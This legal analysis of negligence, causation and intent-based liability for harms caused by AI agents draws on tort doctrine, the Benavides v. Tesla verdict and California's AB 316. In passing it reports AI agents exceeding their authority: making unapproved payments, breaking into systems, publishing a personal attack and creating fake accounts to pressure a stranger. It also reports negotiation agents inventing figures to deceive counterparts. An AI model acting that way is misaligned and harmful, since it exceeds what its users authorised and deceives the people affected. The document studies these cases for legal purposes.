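In *Liability for Distributed AI* (1996), Curtis Karnow, a lawyer who later became a California judge, argued that AI agents were certain to malfunction but that nobody could foresee how or when. Nobody can fully test even an ordinary program, he pointed out, because one that accepts 20 commands has more than 10 trillion possible sequences of ten. Agents would be even harder to test because they would run on unfamiliar computers and work with other agents that their makers had never seen. He concluded that the law at the time could not settle who was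 liable. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), he still thought negligence and strict liability were probably insufficient for autonomous robots.

Not knowing when a system will go wrong is less unusual than it may seem, and it is a less serious problem than not knowing how. A trucking company knows that some of its drivers will crash this year but not which ones, and courts readily call such crashes foreseeable. Karnow's 1996 article also explains that courts use foreseeability to adapt the law to new technology and changing public policy, which is some reason to expect them to do the same for AI agents.

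Rachum-Twaig argues in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* that AI is unforeseeable by design, because a designer who could list the right action for every situation would not need AI. Rachum-Twaig accepts that a self-driving car that runs a red light causes a foreseeable type of harm, even if nobody can explain why it did so. But a sufficiently general machine could cause almost any type of harm. Victims would lose their cases if courts called those harms unforeseeable. Calling them all foreseeable would make the foreseeability requirement meaningless, and companies would pay for accidents they could not have avoided.

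Rachum-Twaig would presume that a company was negligent unless it had adopted certain safeguards, such as monitoring, an emergency brake and continuing updates, so nobody would have to predict a particular failure.

The conclusion depends partly on Rachum-Twaig's definition of "AI" as programs whose behavior is inherently unexplainable or unforeseeable, which Rachum-Twaig acknowledges may not describe today's robots. Also, a system that could do almost anything may still be much more likely to do some things than others. People can cause almost any type of harm too, but when someone sues an employer for failing to supervise a violent employee, the court looks at what the employer knew about that employee's past behavior. Developers can similarly learn about a system's past behavior from test results and incident reports.

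*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of surprise. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in a game of Go. If AlphaGo had sensed that it was losing and called in a bomb threat, that would have been a very different kind of surprise. Selbst thought that the AI tools then in use could surprise people only in the first way. If a diagnostic tool makes a mistake, a patient suffers the kind of harm that misdiagnosis always causes.

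Selbst contrasts this with a hypothetical from Ryan Calo. A self-driving hybrid car, designed to experiment with ways of saving fuel, learns that it is more efficient when it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its engine in the garage overnight and kills the whole household with carbon monoxide. The designers had expected crashes, but not carbon monoxide poisoning. Selbst considers the example unrealistic for a machine programmed only to drive.

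Even so, Selbst argues that AI errors create a new kind of unforeseeability in practice. Doctors may know that a diagnostic tool is sometimes wrong but have no way to tell when, because it finds patterns that people can't check. If using the tool is reasonable, a court can hold doctors liable for all of these errors, which would be strict liability, or for none of them. Selbst expects courts to choose none, because negligence law doesn't require the impossible. Patients would then lose cases they might have won if the doctor had made the same mistake without the tool.

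This argument is convincing for doctors but less so for developers, because a doctor sees one patient at a time while a developer can look at the results for all patients. If a tool misreads 1 percent of 100,000 scans, its developer can expect about 1,000 errors and can try to reduce that number without knowing which patients the errors will affect.

Since 2020, AI systems have also become more autonomous and taken on more kinds of task, which Selbst expected would make the type of harm a problem. When Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a stranger during a cybersecurity exercise, its behavior was closer to the bomb threat than to the strange Go move. But Selbst also noted that this unpredictability could, paradoxically, help victims, because more of what a system does may count as foreseeable if everyone knows it could do anything.

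### When the general kind of harm is enough

Lior wants courts to use a broad description, and thinks existing law already lets them. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and misalignment, and sees little difficulty with the first two. Misalignment is harder because experts constantly warn about it but can rarely say what form it will take next. Lior argues that a broad description is fair because companies know about this problem and release their models anyway, and that a narrow one would let them use the alignment problem as a defense.

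Abungu reports similar positions from Herbosch and Gabriel Weil. Herbosch considers it enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Weil, addressing proximate cause specifically, would hold developers liable if they should have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have predicted the specific injury.

These positions fit *Hughes* and the Restatement, so courts could adopt them without changing the law much. The hard part is choosing the category, because burns and fires are kinds of harm, while misalignment is a kind of cause. A developer who knows that an AI might be misaligned still doesn't know whether to worry about a kitchen fire or a false accusation.

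Lior also cites a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the Earth's resources. She takes it as evidence that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. The thought experiment shows that people have imagined a catastrophe, but a reasonable developer doesn't have to guard against everything that anyone has imagined. A description like "an agent with access to a stove may start a fire" is more useful to a jury, because the harm is specific enough to suggest what the developer could have done about it.

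### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu agrees that a foreseeable category should be enough, but thinks other scholars haven't fully explained why the law should favor the victim when an AI does something unexpected. Abungu argues that it should because the unpredictability comes from the developers' own decisions.

Abungu borrows an example from a later article by Selbst and two colleagues. Engineers who define a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee have decided that the source of the water is outside the problem. AI developers also decide what to leave out. They choose large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more than designs that are easier to understand, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a visible series of simple questions. They also often reward a model for good results and let it find its own methods.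 Abungu thinks a company that accepted unpredictability in exchange for performance should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defense.

Abungu considers three objections. The first is that unpredictability is inherent in complex systems. Abungu replies that developers chose to build such systems despite the known risks. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on making their models easier to understand. Abungu replies that they treat this work as secondary to performance and do it mainly in reaction to problems their designs created. The third is that the whole industry uses these methods, but *The T.J. Hooper* showed that a whole industry can be careless.

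The argument is more convincing about autonomy than about opacity. A developer can easily choose whether an agent may turn on a stove without permission. But nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so a rule requiring an understandable design would in practice prohibit building one. A deliberate choice also isn't necessarily negligent. Courts don't consider carmakers negligent merely for choosing to build cars that can go fast enough to kill people.

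Abungu compares the proposal to cases where courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's own conduct had made the facts hard to establish. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool with nobody watching. The hotel had not provided a lifeguard, who could have seen what happened as well as tried to save them. California's Supreme Court therefore required the hotel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. The comparison works well for a developer that kept no records of what its agent did, but less well for one that kept full records of a model nobody yet knows how to interpret.

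Abungu would mainly change how judges decide duty, and only for personal injury claims against developers. Judges would ask only whether a person suffered an injury because of an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Under current law in a state such as New York, where judges look closely at the particular facts, the developer could argue that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it, the case would end.

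Judges in Iowa and Nebraska presume that a duty exists but can reject it on public policy grounds. Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. Oregon's courts already treat duty as almost automatic, so nothing would change there.

Rachum-Twaig disagrees about where plaintiffs will have trouble, and considers duty fairly easy to establish compared with breach and causation. This is probably right for physical injuries, since American courts usually recognize a duty in those cases without much argument. Still, plaintiffs who lose on duty may never see the developer's test records. Abungu notes that Kentucky changed its rule because judges had been ending too many cases early.

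Abungu is too optimistic in leaving proximate cause unchanged on the grounds that juries already give both sides a fair chance. An unexpected chain of events is a recognized reason for a claim to fail at that stage, and an AI developer will argue that this is what happened. A plaintiff could win on duty under Abungu's broad category and then lose because the jury accepted the developer's narrow description.

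### Whether every AI harm becomes foreseeable

AI models are known to make mistakes. If that makes every mistake foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement no longer protects any developer, and negligence starts to look like strict liability. Rachum-Twaig and Selbst both see this danger.

The main reply is that the victim still has to prove a breach. Suppose a million homes use the agent that controls stoves, and it causes ten fires a year, each doing $1 million of damage. Requiring the resident to confirm before a burner comes on would cost $2 per home each year and prevent nine of the fires. A developer that leaves out this step saves $2 million a year but causes $9 million of avoidable damage, so a jury would probably find the developer careless.

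A developer that includes the confirmation step can still expect about one fire a year. That fire is foreseeable, but its victim will lose a negligence claim if no other reasonable precaution would have prevented it. The same victim would win under strict liability. A broad description therefore lets more victims argue about precautions, but they can still lose that argument.

The reply is much weaker if a plaintiff can argue that releasing an unpredictable model was itself the careless act. The model's known unpredictability would then prove the breach and make almost any resulting injury part of the risk that made the release careless. The developer could dispute little except whether its model caused the harm. Abungu wants breach to remain a detailed inquiry into what the developer did, but a jury that accepted this argument might see no need for one. Courts could limit the problem by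 requiring plaintiffs to name a specific precaution, or by having juries weigh a model's benefits before finding its release careless.

Another objection comes from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites. They argue that negligence liability for unforeseeable harms is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because nobody can take precautions against something they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that developers can still take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. A simpler and more persuasive example is a timer that turns off any burner after 30 minutes. It would limit the danger whether the agent was trying to heat the house, had misread a recipe or had been hacked, and an engineer could install it without predicting which of these would happen.

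### How warnings and test results change what is foreseeable

Juries judge a developer by what it knew or should have known at the time, so a harm that seems far-fetched one year may be foreseeable the next. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary users are poor at predicting what an AI will do because it sounds human, which leads them to expect human common sense. Developers could learn much more by testing their models, but they have little incentive to look for problems that might make them liable. Rane wants regulators to require testing and publication, and courts to base responsibility on what each party knew or should have known about the system.

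Rane cites a trial over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example of companies shifting blame to users. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury held Tesla liable but placed most of the fault on the driver, so Rane is only partly right that it found Tesla's argument unconvincing.

Published tests make it harder for a developer to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. Before July 2026, a company whose agent attacked an uninvolved software project might have called this kind of harm speculative. Now that AISI has reported what its agents did in that month's tests, a company that gives a similar agent unrestricted internet access will have trouble making that argument. California's lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raises the harder question of what OpenAI should have known beforehand.

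A report about one company's model can also be used against another company, because a reasonable developer keeps up with its field. It is weaker evidence against the other company, though, because attack rates in AISI's simulations varied widely between models, and that company could reasonably say that its own model had behaved well. The report would show that the other company should have tested for such attacks, but it wouldn't show that the company should have expected them.

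A report published in October can't show that a developer was careless to release a model in July. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after release, so the report may show that leaving the model unchanged in November was careless.

Specific warnings are much more useful to a plaintiff than general ones. A developer can infer both a danger and a precaution from a test report that describes which tools an agent had and what it did with them, but can't infer a precaution from a notice that AI can make mistakes. But researchers have published so many warnings that a lawyer can probably find one to fit almost any accident afterward. To avoid hindsight bias, jurors would have to consider whether a developer who read all of those warnings beforehand would have had reason to act on that one.

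Warnings can also help the developer, because they make harm foreseeable to its customers. Rachum-Twaig points out that if AI's risks are foreseeable, a company could argue that users should have expected them too, and perhaps accepted them. Suppose the developer of the hospital's scheduling agent had published the agent's error rate for urgent cases, and the hospital had still let it rank heart patients without supervision. The developer would have a good argument that the hospital was careless. It could not argue that the patient was careless, because the patient had never seen the error rate. The patient's family could also use the published rate as evidence against both the developer and the hospital.

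## Proving causation and dividing fault

A victim who shows that a company was careless must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. Under the but-for test, jurors ask what would have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. If the harm would probably have happened anyway, the victim loses. The jurors' question is easy to answer for a bug that has the same effect every time. If Delta is right that one test would have revealed the fault in CrowdStrike's update, testing would have prevented the outage. The question is much harder to answer for an AI model that fails once in several thousand runs, because a carefully trained model would also fail sometimes.

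### When a careful developer's model would also have failed

Suppose a carelessly trained agent does serious harm in 3 of every 10,000 runs, and careful training would have cut that to 1. Carelessness then caused two of the three harms, but nobody can tell which two. For each victim, there is a two-thirds chance that careful training would have prevented the harm. A civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so all three can win.

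If careful training would only have cut the failure rate from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, carelessness accounts for one failure in three. All three victims then lose their cases, including the one whom careful training would have spared.

In general, if the careless model fails at rate *p* and a careful one would fail at rate *q*, the share of failures due to carelessness is

(p − q) / p

This is more than one half only if *p* is more than twice *q*. If *p* is exactly twice *q*, the odds are even and the victim still loses. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained the rule in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), written before a trial over a Tesla crash. A Florida judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are at best evenly balanced.

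The arithmetic also holds only if the careful model would have failed in some of the same runs, and it might not have. Changes in training can affect a model's behavior widely, so a careful model might have handled all three of these requests well and failed on two others. A victim could argue that careful training would have spared them, even if it would have harmed somebody else. The best evidence would be a replay of the victim's own request on a carefully trained version. AISI's replays of Mythos 5's attack came close to this, but they changed the facts given to the model and kept the same weights. Retraining a large model for one lawsuit would usually cost too much. The developer might have a later, better-trained version, but it would probably differ in other ways too.

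A victim's lawyer can avoid most of these problems by blaming a missing safeguard instead of the training. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the lawyer can point out that a program that blocks all deletions would have prevented the loss. Causation is then fairly simple to prove, even if nobody knows why the agent deleted the records.

### Rules that make causation easier to prove

Some American courts let patients recover for a lost chance of survival. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. Jurors found that his chance of surviving had been 37.5 percent, so his family would have recovered nothing for his death under the but-for test. Massachusetts's highest court upheld an award of 37.5 percent of the full damages for the death, or $328,125 out of $875,000. On the same principle, if a developer left out a safeguard that had a 40 percent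 chance of preventing a $1 million loss, the victim would recover $400,000.

This approach would also make a developer's total liability match the harm its carelessness caused. The table assumes 10 million runs of the careless agent and a loss of $10,000 per failure, so the agent causes $30 million in total harm.

| Failures per 10,000 runs with careful training | Harm due to carelessness | Total damages under the but-for test | Total damages if each victim recovers in proportion to the odds |
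|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

But the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, and Florida's Supreme Court had rejected the idea even for patients in *Gooding v. University Hospital* (1984). Doctors also have survival statistics for each stage of a cancer, while the only comparable figures for an AI safeguard may be in the developer's own test results.

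A victim can also ask the court to infer fault from the accident itself. Under res ipsa loquitur, the victim generally has to show that such accidents don't usually happen unless someone was careless, and that the careless party was probably the defendant. Product liability law allows a similar inference: jurors may find a defect because a product malfunctioned in normal use. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. However, courts do not allow jurors to infer negligence from every accident. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* describes a Florida case in which a motorcycle tipped over and injured a passenger. The trial judge had told jurors that they could infer the driver's negligence unless he proved otherwise, and the appeals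 court ordered a new trial.

A failure is better evidence that the developer was careless than that carelessness caused the harm. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with one failure in 10,000 runs, and half are careless, with three. Careless developers then account for three of every four failures, so a jury could reasonably infer carelessness from a failure. But careful training would have prevented only two of the four, so the chance that carelessness caused a given failure is exactly 50%. The victim might still win, because jurors usually decide breach and causation separately, and each is more likely than not: the chance of breach is three in four, and the chance that a breach caused the harm is two in three.

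The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in September 2022 would have made causation easier to prove. If a company's breach of duty was reasonably likely to have influenced an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, the court would have presumed that it did. The victim would still have had to prove that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the output or failure had led to the damage. For AI systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, the company could have avoided the presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise.

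A victim in the 2-in-10,000 example might have benefited, since a court could call a one-in-three chance "reasonably likely". But the company could have rebutted the presumption, perhaps by proving that most of the failures would have happened anyway. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new product liability rules include their own presumptions, but victims who sue for carelessness depend on each country's law.

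### The records a victim needs

A victim needs a log of the agent's run to prove who did what. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes requiring developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident records of an agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and approvals. But even a perfect log showing that an agent sent a payment without asking anyone would not show how often a better-trained agent would have done so. To prove that care would have made a difference, the victim also needs the company's internal records, such as test results with and without a safeguard, reports of earlier failures, and notes on why the company chose its training data.

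The victim usually starts with very little of this evidence. A user may have a copy of the conversation, while the deployer has the tool calls and permissions and the developer has the test results. A stranger harmed by the agent may have nothing. American plaintiffs can demand relevant records once their lawsuit is under way, but they don't always get them easily. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old who died in a crash asked a judge to punish Tesla, alleging that it had repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests.

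If a company destroys evidence when it should expect a lawsuit, a judge can sometimes tell jurors to assume that the evidence was unfavorable. That rule is little help when the company never kept logs. Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and let courts shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. California's hotel drowning case gives some support for this. Without such a rule, a company could benefit in court from keeping poor records.

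### How a jury divided fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires an attentive driver. He was pressing the accelerator and going 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

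McGee admitted that he would have seen the intersection if he had looked up. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash. But an injury can have several but-for causes, and the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to stop paying attention. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on this kind of road although its manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months McGee owned it. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on.

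The plaintiffs could not fully explain what the software had done. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but had neither braked nor warned McGee about them. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. She also conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot. Judge Bloom still let the design claims go to a jury, because the plaintiffs only had to show that a safer design would probably have made a difference. Her ruling is good evidence for the bug analogy. The claims were for product liability, but a negligence plaintiff could prove causation in the same way.

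In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought the award against Tesla to about $243 million. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, but the jury still assigned him a share. Tesla does not have to pay that share, about $86 million, so the plaintiffs have only McGee's settlement to cover it.

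Tesla's 33 percent is its share of responsibility, not the probability that its design caused the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that McGee's distraction was a but-for cause, and the jury found that Tesla's design was also a cause. If jurors had thought a better design had only a 33 percent chance of preventing the crash, the plaintiffs would have won nothing.

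Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It complained that the plaintiffs had distracted the jury with accusations about its handling of the crash data, even though the judge had already found no bad faith. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla's appeal is pending. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (July 2026), written with three other industry groups, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. This is a serious argument about automatic braking, because Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. It is less convincing about Autopilot's use on that road, which Tesla already knew was unsuitable. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash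 verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, about $128 million.

### Dividing fault when an agent chooses the steps

McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, whereas the user of an AI agent may only give it a goal. Yao proposes using the log to classify the step that caused the harm, and then applying the rules courts already use for people who work together.

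If the user controlled every step, the AI was just a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, the user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer may be liable for giving the agent dangerous powers without adequate checks. If the AI gave advice and a person acted on it, fault depends on whether the AI's interface made its uncertainty clear and whether the person checked the advice. An agent may also drift, pursuing a new goal that no user gave it. Yao compares this to a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for private business and the employer stops being liable. The user then isn't liable, and the developer is liable for a defective design.

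Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, so Yao would ask why the agent could commit him to a large payment without his approval. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent broad authority to spend. But he lost only money, so the economic loss rule could defeat a negligence claim regardless of what the log showed about fault.

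In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. On Yao's analysis, the agent began with a delegated goal and drifted from it when it wrote the attack. The operator's share of the fault depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

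Yao's approach is useful because a court can apply it without ruling on the model's intent, but it has two weaknesses. First, it compares the AI to a human contractor, who pays for their own careless methods. An AI cannot pay, so the comparison explains why the user should not pay but not why the developer should. To make the developer pay, the victim still needs to prove a defective design or negligence. Second, the line between an unauthorized means and a new goal depends on how someone describes what the agent did. A lawyer could describe Mythos 5's attack either as a way to complete its cybersecurity challenge or as a goal of its own.

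Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they approve them automatically. Automatic approval also matters for causation, because a confirmation step would not have saved Heyneman if he would have clicked "yes" without reading.

### When the model is open-weight

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it without the publisher's involvement. Suppose a small company retrains such a model to control irrigation, and a farmer's copy floods a neighbor's barn, causing $1 million of damage. The company had set no limit on the flow of water, the farmer had ignored two alerts, and the publisher had skipped a test that would have shown that the model often ignored commands to stop. A jury might assign 60 percent of the fault to the company, 30 percent to the farmer and 10 percent to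 the publisher.

In a state like Florida, each defendant would generally pay only its own share. If the company couldn't pay, the neighbor would get $400,000. Some other states use joint and several liability, under which the neighbor could collect the whole $1 million from the publisher. The publisher would then have to recover what it could from the others. Its risk may therefore depend more on the state's rule than on its share of the fault.

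The publisher has two good arguments about causation. It can say that the company's retraining created the problem, or that the company would otherwise have downloaded a rival's model with the same flaw. The neighbor has an unusual advantage in testing these arguments, because an expert can download the original model and its rivals and run each thousands of times without anyone's permission. But the publisher has no log of the flood, so the neighbor would have to get one from the company or the farmer.

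### What California's AB 316 rules out

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants in civil cases from avoiding these questions by arguing that the AI acted on its own and that no person or business caused the harm. The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which would include the publisher, the company and the farmer in the irrigation example.

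The law changed less than it may seem to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which the defense that the bill bars had succeeded, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. The committee also noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, agreed that it would not make a case easier to prove.

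Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges might read California's AB 316 as excluding any evidence about how an AI had behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remain available, according to a later legislative analysis (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

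A developer therefore cannot defend itself before a California jury just by saying that its agent made an independent decision. It can still win by arguing that a carefully trained agent would have failed in 2 of every 10,000 runs instead of 3. It can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which may persuade a jury for much the same reasons as the forbidden defense. The law mentions only the comparative fault of another "person or entity", and an AI system is legally neither. A jury presumably can't assign 40 percent of the fault to the model and leave the victim to bear that part of the loss.

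## Crimes and civil wrongs that require intent

California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI, but it doesn't help a prosecutor or plaintiff who has to prove what someone intended or knew. If the harm began with an innocent instruction, there may be no one with the necessary mental state, even when a human who did what the AI did could go to prison.

### When a person uses AI to commit a crime

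Intent-based law works well when a person wants the crime to happen. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did most of the work, but the hackers wanted the break-ins, so their guilt doesn't depend on what went on inside Claude. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) calls this kind of case straightforward and notes that a user's prompts can serve as evidence.

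Courts have dealt with unwitting go-betweens for centuries. In one old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave part of it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, and his wife was an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out a crime without knowing it. The same doctrine covers people whom an AI agent hires. Krook imagines an agent that splits a terrorist attack into errands, such as buying fertilizer and renting storage space, and hires a different person online for each. The user who ordered the attack is guilty, but the people hired are not, because none of them knows enough about it.

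Convicting a user is harder when the agent commits a different crime from the one the user wanted. In English law, foresight of a crime is only evidence that a person intended to assist or encourage it. Krook writes that a user who foresaw a larger crime of the same kind as possible is generally responsible for it, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016).

### When the instruction was innocent

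In another of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, with hired humans running the meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime. The hired helpers may not have known they were involved in one, and nobody can prosecute the agent.

Something similar can happen when a chatbot only talks. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, planning to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the app Replika about his plan, and it had replied, "That's very wise." Krook argues that a human who wrote this would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime, because English law requires very little encouragement. The judge who sentenced Chail found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he acted, but did not focus on Replika's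 liability.

Krook counts 20 outcomes, one for each of four parties in five scenarios. The party is clearly guilty in one, guilt depends on the facts in ten, and the party is not guilty in nine. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, and Krook opposes prosecuting AI agents. Still, a human is certain to be guilty only in the scenario where the user is deliberately criminal.

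### Computer crime

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its principal offenses require different mental states, but none can be committed through carelessness alone.

| Offense | Mental state about the access or command | Mental state about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intended the unauthorized access | None |
| Computer fraud | Knew of the unauthorized access | Intended to defraud |
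| Damage by sending code or a command | Knew they were sending it | Intended the damage |
| Reckless damage | Intended the unauthorized access | Recklessly caused the damage |
| Damage and loss | Intended the unauthorized access | None |

In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to protect people who access someone else's files by accident. According to the Senate's report, the conduct had to be the person's conscious objective.

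*United States v. Morris* (1991) shows how the law treats software that does more than its author wanted. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that was meant to spread quietly between computers and expose their weak security. He misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed machines across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorized access, and the law at the time did not require intent to cause damage.

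Morris wanted his program to enter strangers' computers. A company that tests an agent on its own network usually doesn't want that, and neither did the Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. Both may have risked unauthorized access, but that isn't the same as intending it. If an engineer sees from the logs that an agent is inside another company's server and lets it continue, however, a prosecutor can argue that the access is intentional from then on.

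Victims can also sue under the CFAA, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating a break-in counts toward that amount. But they have to prove a violation, including the required mental state. Congress expressly barred lawsuits under the act for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim arguing that a hacking agent was a badly designed product therefore has to sue under state law, where the economic loss rule may defeat the claim.

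### Fraud

In a civil fraud case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and meant the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Criminal fraud usually requires an intent to defraud.

AI agents can lie without anyone asking them to. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, ran 100 contract negotiations between AI agents and found that the agents made up budget limits and costs to get better terms, though their instructions had not mentioned these tactics. If a company's purchasing agent did this to a real supplier, the company might not learn of the lie until the supplier complained.

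The supplier would have some remedies that don't depend on intent. American contract law often lets a party cancel a deal if an important false statement, even an innocent one, led it to agree. Gervais and Nay also point out that a company is generally liable for false statements by an agent that appears to have authority to speak for it. That rule helps less with fraud, because a court must still find that somebody had a fraudulent state of mind before it can attribute the fraud to the company.

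The supplier's best argument for fraud is probably that a person can be liable for presenting a statement as checked when they know nobody has checked it, even if they don't know it is false. A company that advertises its agent's figures as verified, when it knows they aren't, would itself run that risk.

### Defamation and *Walters v. OpenAI*

The mental state that defamation requires depends on who the victim is. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, but a public figure has to prove actual malice, which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

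In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.

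*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes much of the ruling in Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a chatbot it knew would invent facts. Judge Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every error no matter how careful it was. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. The judge also treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors, and Walters had not disputed it.

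Walters's claim had other weaknesses. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman therefore thinks the case offers limited guidance, but he reads the ruling as implying that any company that takes steps to prevent invented facts is safe from a finding of actual malice.

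That reading is plausible for a first mistake. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents accusations, but nobody there knew about this one before Riehl read it. The company would have a weaker defense if Walters had reported the error and ChatGPT had kept repeating it, because somebody at OpenAI would then have known the statement was false. Existing defamation law can therefore deal much better with a falsehood that a chatbot repeats after someone reports it than with the first occurrence, even if the first occurrence ruins a public figure's reputation.

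### Other ways to find a guilty mind

Some crimes require only recklessness, so prosecutors don't always have to prove that somebody wanted the harm. Gervais and Nay consider recklessness promising because it focuses on the decision to deploy an agent. Developers know that agents keep pursuing a goal when something blocks them, so a company that deploys one in finance or healthcare without adequate safeguards can't easily call the result a pure accident.

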